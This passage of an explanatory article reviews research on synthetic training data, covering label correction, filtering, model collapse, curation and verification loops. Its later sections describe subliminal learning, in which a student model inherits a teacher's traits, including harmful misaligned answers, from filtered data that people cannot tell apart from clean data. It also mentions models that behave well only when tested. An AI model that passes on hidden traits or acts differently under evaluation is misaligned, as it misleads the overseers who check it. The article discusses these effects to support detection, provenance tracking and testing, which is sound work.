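| Add human data | Collecting and labelling it | The generator relies on the wrong cues | Synthetic examples that cost the same in total |

Relabelling works well when a generator produces varied text but strays from the requested category. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, had GPT-3 write at least 5,600 texts for each of eight classification tasks. They made the texts more varied by penalising words that GPT-3 had already used often and by making its word choices more random, but both methods also produced more wrong labels. When they used both methods and then corrected every wrong label, the classifiers trained on the texts became 14.4 percentage points more accurate. Removing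 texts that fitted none of the categories didn't help much, possibly because it left fewer examples to train on. Relabelling would help less with a newer generator that makes fewer mistakes.

Softening labels suits examples that people still disagree about after reading a clear codebook, but it works poorly for plain mistakes. If a picture meant to show a crane (the bird) shows a construction crane, a label of "50% bird" still teaches the classifier something false. In the mixup study, labels softened according to people's confidence gave the best results, though softening without human answers might have done as well.

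Discarding examples requires no new labels. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports that the benefit depended on the size of the dataset and how many labels were wrong. The filters did better than removing the same number of examples at random, so they were finding lower-quality examples. One filter, confident learning, trains four models on different parts of the data to find suspicious labels, which takes about four times as much compute as a single training run.

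Filtering also limits what a model can learn. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes a "verification ceiling" for synthetic code, which can only be as good as the checks that select it. Even so, models trained on synthetic solutions did about as well as those trained on human solutions to the same problems.

If every picture labelled "crane" shows the machine instead of the bird, discarding the wrong ones leaves no pictures for that label. The developer has to write a clearer prompt and generate the pictures again. The developer also has to check the new pictures, because a changed prompt can introduce new errors.

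Human data can help even in small amounts. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets for checking facts and answering questions from evidence. Replacing up to 90% of the examples lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained only on synthetic data. Getting the same improvement from more synthetic data took about ten times as many examples.

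If a human example costs $1.30, as in *Human or Synthetic?*, and is as useful as ten synthetic ones, synthetic examples are the cheaper option when they cost less than 13 cents each. PADMÉ's filtered conversation pairs cost about 2.4 cents each. But a low price doesn't help if the generator never produces the kind of example that is missing.

Developers can also combine remedies. *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?* (2024) describes a procedure in which a model first corrects labels automatically. People then relabel the examples most likely to be wrong, and a program filters out the most doubtful of the rest. The program removes three times as many examples as people just corrected, a rough estimate of how many they would correct in the next few rounds.

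### Testing a remedy with matched training runs

A developer can test whether a remedy helped by training the same network with and without it, keeping everything else the same, including the amount of real data and the training settings. The last column of the table gives a suitable comparison for each remedy. Without that comparison, a developer might credit a filter with an improvement that any smaller dataset would have given, or credit human answers with the effect of softer labels.

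Suppose both networks classify the same 2,000 real examples. The network trained on corrected data gets 120 right that the other gets wrong, and gets 80 wrong that the other gets right. It is 2 points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. That margin covers only the choice of test examples. Results also vary with the network's random starting point and the batch of generated data. Chung and colleagues therefore generated three datasets for each condition and trained five classifiers on each dataset, or 15 per condition.

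The test examples have to be real, with labels that people have checked, because good results on synthetic data don't guarantee good results on real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) proves this with a deliberately constructed case. The researchers built a training set from synthetic examples and some real ones with reversed labels. The resulting classifier came within 0.17 points of the lowest possible error on synthetic data. On real data, it came within 0.16 points of the error rate they had designed the set to cause.

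Image generators show a milder version of the same problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), researchers trained a standard image classifier on pictures from each of 13 generators, then tested it on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on images from the same generator | Accuracy on real photographs |
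|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| FLUX-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the oldest generator in the table, yet the classifier trained on its images performed best on real photographs. The researchers suggest that categories are easier to tell apart in generated images than in real ones, which would fit a dataset of clear, typical examples.

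### When better labels don't produce a better model

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) directly tests whether cleaner synthetic labels lead to better classifiers. A Qwen model wrote texts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba for two tasks, sorting news by topic and detecting sentiment. For each of the eight task-language pairs, five methods each selected 64 texts from the same pool. The researchers then trained a classifier on each selection plus the same 64 real examples.

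| How the method selected texts | Labels judged correct | Classifier's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Took the first 64 | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Took those with the highest judged quality | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Combined quality, complexity and variety | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Removed texts that failed automatic checks, then chose at random | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Removed texts that failed automatic checks, then ranked the rest | 90.4% | 0.163 |

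The method with the most correct labels did no better than taking the first 64 texts. Within each combination, the rank correlation between label correctness and the classifier's score averaged only 0.04.

But this is weak evidence that label quality doesn't matter. All the scores were very low, and in three combinations nearly every method gave the same score. When the researchers left those three out, the correlation rose to 0.50. The experiment used only one random seed, and none of the differences from the first method was larger than the uncertainty. A larger Qwen model judged the labels without any human check, so it may have shared the generator's errors. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't assume a cleaner selection will train a better model.

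Corrections that people approve of don't necessarily improve a classifier trained on them either. In *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), language models looked for unreasonable labels in two datasets of emotions in text. In human evaluations, GPT-4 could distinguish reasonable labels from unreasonable ones and suggest better alternatives. Yet replacing or removing the doubtful labels changed the trained classifiers' F1 scores by at most 0.01.

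People are also poor judges of which documents will be useful for training. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several automatic filters with the judgements of 16 AI graduate students and professors, who labelled about 500 web documents. It measured agreement as the chance that a filter ranks a document people approved above one they rejected. A filter based on a language model had about 82% agreement, but models trained on the text it selected scored only about 28.5% on a set of standard tests. Several simpler filters led to test scores above 31%, although the best and the worst of them both had only about 73% agreement. These results don't undermine human agreement as a test of labels such as "toxic", which depend on human judgement in a way that usefulness for training doesn't.

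*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models could learn reasoning better from synthetic solutions with wrong final answers than from correct solutions written by people. The researchers attribute this to how closely the training text resembles the model's own output. Rewording the human solutions to match the model's style also improved results. As with the K2 Team's unverified text, this finding doesn't apply to a classifier's training examples, which each have only one label.

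Correct labels still tend to help. Across the datasets that Chung and colleagues generated, label accuracy, variety and similarity to real text were each associated with higher classifier accuracy. Improving one of these can make another worse, and measuring the combined effect requires training a classifier on the data.

### Adding synthetic data to real data

Medicine provides the broadest evidence on whether synthetic data should replace real data or supplement it. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images, published between January 2020 and September 2025. Only 50 included evidence from human readers, while 101 reported an automatic measure of image quality.

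Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones. In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or tumour, and the Dice coefficient measures how much that outline overlaps the correct one. The median change in this coefficient was −10.2%.

Adding synthetic images to real ones brought modest improvements:

| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Precision (the share of positive answers that are right) | +7.8% |
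| Recall (the share of true cases found) | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Area under the curve (how well the model ranks cases) | +4.0% |
| Dice coefficient for segmentation | +1.2% |

These medians combine very different diseases, types of image and generators. The reviewers judged only 60 of the studies to have a low overall risk of bias, and researchers may also be more likely to publish results in which synthetic data helped. About three-quarters of the studies used generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator. The results support using synthetic medical images as a supplement, but they don't predict how much a particular hospital would gain or show whether images that doctors accept are better for training than images they would reject.

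### Model collapse

So far, each remedy has involved a single round of training. In a retraining loop, each model trains on examples made by the previous one, then makes examples for the next. This can lead to model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety, even if every example looks plausible.

A normal distribution is simple enough to show why. Suppose a program draws 100 values from one, fits a new normal distribution to them, discards the values and draws 100 more from the fitted distribution. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

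σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of values and x̄ is their average. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because values lie closer to their own average than to the true centre of the distribution. Each round keeps an expected share of 1 − 1/n of the variance. With 100 values per round, the expected share left after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance, even less than the average, which is pulled up by a few runs that keep a large variance. The centre of the distribution also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias from each variance estimate, but random errors would still build up and leave the median run with only about 36% of its original variance.

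Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, about one value in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the centre. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, fewer than one in a million is that far out, if the centre hasn't moved. Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 values per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still about 99% of the original.

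Keeping the old data changes the result much more. Suppose the program adds each new batch of 100 values to all the earlier ones and fits the distribution to the whole collection. Round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²), so the loss gets smaller each round as the new batch becomes a smaller part of the collection. About 98.4% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and the total expected loss stays below 1.7% however long the loop runs. The disadvantage is that the training set is 100 times as large by the hundredth round.

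In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) strengthens earlier results of this kind for normal distributions and linear regression. Earlier work had mostly described what happens on average, while Ott proves that collapse occurs with probability 1 unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the loop keeps old data.

The best-known experiments replaced the original data with generated text. Shumailov and colleagues, who named model collapse, reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on generated text first lost rare content and later much of their variety. After nine generations, one model continued a passage about church architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original data and accumulating synthetic data alongside it could prevent errors from growing without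 limit. Dohmatob and colleagues then argued that harm can persist unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Both findings can hold because an error that stops growing can still be larger than it would have been with real data alone.

Overall scores can hide the early stages of model collapse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, trained a Llama model on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its skills on school maths problems. Some skills that were already strong, including handling data and money, improved, while algebra and scheduling, which were weak, got worse.

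Luo and colleagues then had a model write new questions about its weak skills, which they identified from its pattern of right and wrong answers. They kept questions for which the model gave several plausible but different answers, because these are neither too easy nor far beyond its ability. A stronger model checked the answers. A small Qwen model averaged 71.1% on four reasoning tests before this training, 71.5% after training on ordinary self-generated questions, 71.9% with human data and 72.9% with targeted questions. The improvement is small, but it shows that regenerating data repeatedly can work when an outside model supplies reliable answers.

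*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes several warning signs of collapse. A model's most common words become more probable, its text contains fewer distinct phrases, and its performance on rare subjects drops early. A developer can monitor all three without asking people to judge every new batch.

Models can also form a loop with one another, as when several developers train on the same released data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, 2026) represent these models as a network in which each trains on its own real data and the others' output. They find that sharing synthetic data makes the models more alike. Whether the network becomes stable depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and how errors can circulate among the models. The analysis covers only behaviour close to an equilibrium,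 and the experiments used artificial data and small CIFAR-10 images.

### How human approval can narrow a category

Having people approve every example may not stop this narrowing and can even cause it. Suppose 30% of the pictures labelled "bird" show atypical birds, such as penguins. People accept typical birds 90% of the time and atypical ones 60% of the time. The next model trains only on the accepted pictures and reproduces their proportions exactly.

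| Round | Atypical share of generated pictures | Pictures people accept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 81% |
| After 1 | 22% | 83% |
| After 2 | 16% | 85% |
| After 3 | 11% | 87% |
| After 4 | 8% | 88% |
| After 5 | 5% | 88% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of atypical to typical birds by 0.6 / 0.9, or two-thirds. The agreement rate rises even though neither people's judgement nor the quality of the pictures has improved. A developer who tracked only that rate would think the data was getting better.

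If half of each training set comes from the original pictures, the share of atypical birds settles at about 23.5% instead of falling towards zero. The developer could also set a quota for atypical birds, but only after recognising them as a separate group.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of this process. The theory was partly inspired by image services such as Midjourney, which offer four pictures for a prompt and let the user enlarge a favourite. Some of these favourites have ended up in public datasets.

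In the theory, a person sees K candidates and chooses candidate x with probability

e^r(x) / Σ e^r(xⱼ)

Here the reward r(x) measures how much people like x, and the sum covers all K candidates. The next model learns the distribution of the chosen examples. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The bird example has the same form, because being accepted at two-thirds of the usual rate is equivalent to having a reward about 0.41 lower.

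Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of e^r, where r is an output's reward, increases every round until all remaining outputs have the highest reward available at the start. The increase is larger when rewards vary more. Outputs that people like even slightly less than the best ones eventually disappear, but outputs tied for best can all remain, so the model may keep variety in features that don't affect people's choices.

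The proof assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, that rewards have an upper limit, and that each new model learns its training distribution perfectly. Real models have limited data and capacity, which adds the random losses described earlier.

Mixing in real data keeps the model from drifting too far. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the drift whenever λ, the amount of curated synthetic data per unit of real data, is below 1 / (K − 1), where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, λ has to be below one-third, so less than a quarter of the training set can be synthetic. The loop may also be stable with more synthetic data, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

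Experiments tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and a classifier, standing in for people, selected 2,500. When the classifier favoured airplanes, the generator ended up making almost nothing else. In a second test, the classifier favoured pictures it was confident about, whatever they showed. The ten categories still became increasingly unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the data, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

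The second test shows that keeping only the examples for which a checker model's confidence is highest can remove some categories, even though the rule doesn't mention any category.

### Selecting by more than one preference

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training loop can keep some variety without real data if the preference used to select examples varies. In the paper's model, each choice follows one preference with probability q and a second preference otherwise. The outputs that score highest under each preference form two separate groups. Under the theory's conditions, both groups survive, and the first group's share approaches q when each group's outputs score low under the other preference.

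The researchers call this overlap in preferences "leakage", and κ₁ and κ₂ measure it in each direction. If the first group's share settles, its final value lies between (q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) and q / (1 − κ₂). With q at 0.5 and both leakages at 0.1, the final share is between 44% and 56%. With both leakages at 0.4, it is between 17% and 83%.

In the ideal case without leakage, the result is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to define a fair compromise. This solution maximises the product of each side's gain over its worst outcome, with each gain raised to a power that represents that side's influence.

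The theory assumes very many candidates per choice, perfect learning and preferences that don't change. It also assumes that outputs outside the two favoured groups become rarer every round, so they eventually vanish. A penguin that neither group of reviewers ranks among its favourites would disappear here too.

Falahati and colleagues found these limits in experiments that repeated the CIFAR-10 loop with up to five preferences, each a classifier's score for a particular category. They measured variety by the entropy of the categories in the generated pictures. With a single preference, the entropy was 0.03, equivalent to about one category. It was 1.10 with two preferences and 1.69 with five, equivalent to about 3.0 and 5.4 equally common categories out of ten. The loop therefore kept roughly as many categories as there were preferences, or slightly more.

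Unequal influence skewed the results more than the simplest version of the theory predicts. If 30% of the choices follow one preference and there is no leakage, the result should be a 30/70 mixture, with an entropy of at least 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.04, so one category had almost completely taken over the data. With a 40/60 split, the entropy was 0.79. A minority of reviewers may therefore need more than proportional influence to keep its preferred examples in the data.

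The researchers also retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two preferences about the length of its answers. The answers stayed more varied in length when the two preferred lengths were further apart. Neither experiment used people's actual choices, so it is still unclear how well the method preserves real differences of opinion.

People's preferences may also change as they get used to what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which the model and its users influence each other, and finds that preferences can drift while variety collapses. The researchers propose steering the loop towards a better outcome by choosing the real data and how much of it to mix in. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images and on news text with GPT-2. If preferences shift, a developer can't rely on current reviewers alone to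 detect category drift, because the reviewers' idea of a typical bird may have changed along with the data. Comparing new examples with judgements collected before the loop began would help.

### What a verifier can add to the loop

Verification can improve the model by adding information from outside the loop. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts or rejects each synthetic example based on a possibly biased estimate of the truth. The paper uses linear regression, in which the model estimates how strongly each input affects an output.

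In their analysis, filtering reduces random error by removing examples that are far from the verifier's view, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's bias. One round of training helps if the reduction in random error is larger than the added bias and enough examples pass the check. Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's view, whether or not that view is correct.

Early progress can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 7, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round closes half the gap between the model and the verifier. The model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, and continues towards 11. It is exactly right after two rounds and gets worse from then on, though it stays closer to the truth than when it started. A stricter verifier would move the model towards 11 faster, but the model would still converge to 11.

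The proof assumes that one true set of values exists, that the verifier's standards stay fixed, and that the developer chooses the inputs in a particular regular pattern. The first assumption is reasonable for a physical measurement, but a subjective category may have no single true value for the model to reach.

Yi and colleagues also tested two kinds of generative model. They trained a generator on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the pictures of each digit. Selecting within each digit kept the easiest digits from dominating the training data, but the verifier still tended to reject digits written in unusual ways.

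The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated pictures, as a group, more closely resemble real ones. The best retrained generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. But the best generator's verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 digits, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. Weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real digits, improved the generator less or made it worse, and without a verifier the pictures deteriorated badly.

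In the second test, a small language model wrote news summaries, and a program kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with summaries written by people. Training on the kept summaries improved performance over the early rounds before it levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear improvement. This filtering also relied on human answers, which a developer often lacks for newly generated data.

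Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a verifier that knows the correct answer and accepts an example if its error is at most δ. Lowering δ makes the accepted answers more accurate, but fewer examples pass, and the accepted inputs may no longer represent the full range of inputs. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, as developers often do to save money, the model's error first fell and then rose as the check became stricter.

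Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the generated answers can help. If a model always gives nearly the same answer to a question, a strict check mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, so the model learns little. More varied answers can include a correct one to a question the model usually gets wrong, but too much randomness leaves too few good examples.

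Their theory covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they supplement it with simulations and experiments on real data. It is therefore better evidence about what can go wrong than about how strictly to check language-model output. A developer can look for the best setting by comparing training runs at several levels of strictness.

A verifier's data may also cover only part of the category. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that can check synthetic examples only against their own data. A hospital with few older patients, for example, might reject realistic images of diseases that mainly affect them. The next model would then make fewer such images, and the hospital would have even less reason to notice the gap. The paper's error bound grows with the distance between the filtered examples and the true population,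 so checking more examples against the same local data wouldn't fix this. The hospital would need images, or reviewers, from places whose patients differ from its own.

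## What people cannot see by inspecting examples

The checks described so far can only find faults visible in individual examples or in patterns across a batch. A dataset can pass all of them and still change a model in a way nobody intended. When several answers are equally good, a model also learns which ones the generator tended to produce, and that tendency can carry information about the generator.

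### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this with pairs of language models, a teacher and a student. Their experiments had four steps:

1. They gave one copy of a base model a trait, such as a preference for owls, through a prompt or extra training. This copy was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote data in a narrow domain, such as number sequences, code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems.
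3. The researchers filtered out every reference to the trait. For number sequences, they discarded any answer that didn't fit a strict format.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining data and then tested it for the trait.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favourite. The controls had also trained on generated numbers, so training on numbers doesn't explain the difference. Code written by the teacher passed on preferences too.

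Misaligned behaviour (harmful answers that developers don't want) spread in the same way. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code solve maths problems, and kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Another experiment used number sequences that excluded numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student model's reply to someone who was fed up with their husband.

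The maths experiment most clearly shows the risk of relying on people's agreement. Every solution was correct, so careful checkers would have had no reason to reject any of them.

Skills can also spread through unrelated examples. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions became better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher. A control student remained at the base model's 26.6%.

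### Why imitation brings other traits with it

Each of a network's weights, the values that training adjusts, affects its answers to many different questions. Training a model to prefer owls therefore also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model that starts from the same original weights can learn to match those numbers by making some of the same weight changes, which also lead it to prefer owls.

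Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. A simplified case with squared error shows the idea. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, and J a matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. One training step of size η then changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The product of this change and Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

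Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights, u and v, which start at 0. In both models, the tendency to write a certain number is u + v, and the preference for owls is u. Extra training raises the teacher's u to 1, so its tendency to write the number also rises to 1. The student is then trained only to match that tendency. Both weights affect it equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student were built differently, so that its tendency to write the number depended on v alone, it would match the teacher by raising v to 1, and its preference for owls would stay at 0.

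The theorem gives the direction of one small step, but it doesn't show that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied which traits students acquire. They compared a model's internal activity with and without the teacher's prompt, and found that the prompt mostly shifted that activity in one direction. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. They also added the shift for each of 16 animals to a Qwen model. For four of the animals, including frogs and giraffes, this didn't change the model's preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals from numbers either.

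### How similar the starting points must be

Training on numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also passed traits to each other, which Cloud and colleagues think happened because the two models probably share a starting point. In 2025 they wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same base model. The press release for the *Nature* version is more cautious, using "mainly" instead of "only".

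*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) describes one way around the condition: Cloud and colleagues could pass knowledge between networks with different architectures if they first trained the student to copy the teacher's behaviour. Training can therefore make two models similar enough for the transfer to work, even if they weren't built alike.

Brockers and colleagues relaxed the condition further in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained a teacher on the digits and trained a student only to match some extra, meaningless outputs of the teacher on random noise. The student recognised digits with accuracy well above chance, although it had never trained on one. This worked even when the student's inner layers started from different random weights, as long as the output layers matched. When the output layer for the digits did not match, accuracy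 stayed at chance.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that subliminal learning in language models doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Some of its students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than finished text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a shared origin still gives the most consistent results. Using a generator from another model family therefore lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

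### Whether related content survived the filter

The researchers read many examples themselves and prompted models to detect the traits, but neither method was reliable. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected a simpler explanation, that the filtered training data still contained meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that had written the numbers couldn't tell better than chance which ones were associated with a trait. A checker model would probably miss the traits too.

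Two other findings support Cloud. If the numbers had some meaning related to owls, students built on other models should have been able to learn it, but they generally couldn't. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also points out that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect, even though a telltale number such as 666 would still be there.

Hickok's explanation fits ordinary prose better. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and filters removed answers that mentioned the country. The preference could pass between different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and models could often identify. Closer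 reading can therefore catch some hidden traits in prose, but there is no sign that it would help with the numbers.

### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

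W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the matrix of original weights, B and A are much thinner matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA with rank 8 trains only 64,000.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 number sequences per dataset. The table shows how often the model named the teacher's favourite animal.

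| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 35.3% | 21.4% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.1% |

The effect was strongest at a middle rank, which varied by animal, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The cat student with rank 8 named cats 39.0% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but 2.6% of the time without one. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit traits reliably.

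The evidence comes mainly from animal preferences in two small open models. A third model, Llama, showed almost no effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the experiments can't show whether the stronger GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA.

Later work contradicts the broader claim. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, transmission no longer peaked at the middle ranks, and the lowest ranks transmitted the trait most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. At the higher ranks, repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times wasn't an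 adequate substitute for more distinct examples.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise a small set of sequences, but that learning the tendency behind the sequences is simpler when there are many different ones. LoRA would favour the simpler solution because it leaves less room for memorising.

Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models, but Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found an effect in four. They gave the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity directly, which transmits a stronger signal than a prompt does.

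LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it. The failure of full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is weak evidence that it would also fail on the millions a developer may have. A new model trained from random weights on another model's text lacks the shared starting point that makes the effect strongest. The risk is greatest when a model trains on data from itself or a closely related model, as happens in a retraining loop if each round starts from the same base model.

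### Records of where the data came from

Since the examples may not reveal the problem, a developer needs to know which model made them. A useful record would list the generator's exact version, base model, any extra training and system prompt. A developer could use it to check whether the generator and student are related and, if the generator is later found to be misaligned, to trace which datasets and models might be affected. Cloud and colleagues write in the *Nature* paper, quoted by Live Science, that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour.

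The record should include models that only selected or ranked examples. Feng and colleagues tested a method that generates no text. It takes existing pairs of answers and keeps those in which a prompt about loving owls most increases a model's relative preference for the better-rated answer. Student models trained on the selected pairs could acquire the preference for owls. Some of the pairs came from public discussion sites such as Stack Exchange, so a model can pass on a trait by choosing examples, even when it wrote none of them.

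### Testing the trained model

Checking examples can show whether their labels are right, and testing the trained model can show what it learned from them, so neither replaces the other. A test may reveal an unwanted trait without showing which of a million examples caused it, and it can only find behaviour that someone thought to test for.

The best comparison is with a control model trained the same way on data from a neutral generator. As with wrong labels, ruling out a misalignment rate above 1% takes about 300 answers, none of them misaligned.

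The wording of the questions can hide a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models gave "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. Testers should include open-ended tasks, such as writing a short story. They should also test with the system prompts used in training and those planned for deployment, because system prompts made a large difference for the cat student.

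A student may not acquire exactly its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits, and some of Nief and colleagues' wolf students preferred wolverines. The direction of a preference can also get lost. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named cats 42% of the time and students of cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The direction did matter for the colour crimson, where the figures were 65% for students of teachers that loved it and 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

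A small trial run can also give false reassurance, because the same data may have little effect under one training setup and a strong effect under another. The final tests have to be run on the model that people will use.

Even thorough questioning could miss a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, as Cloud and colleagues warn. Researchers are therefore looking for traits inside the model. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes LoRA made to a student's weights into words, and identified the trait of nearly every student without seeing its training data. Their 35 traits were simple, such as animals, colours and household objects, so it is unclear whether the method would reveal a tendency to give harmful advice.
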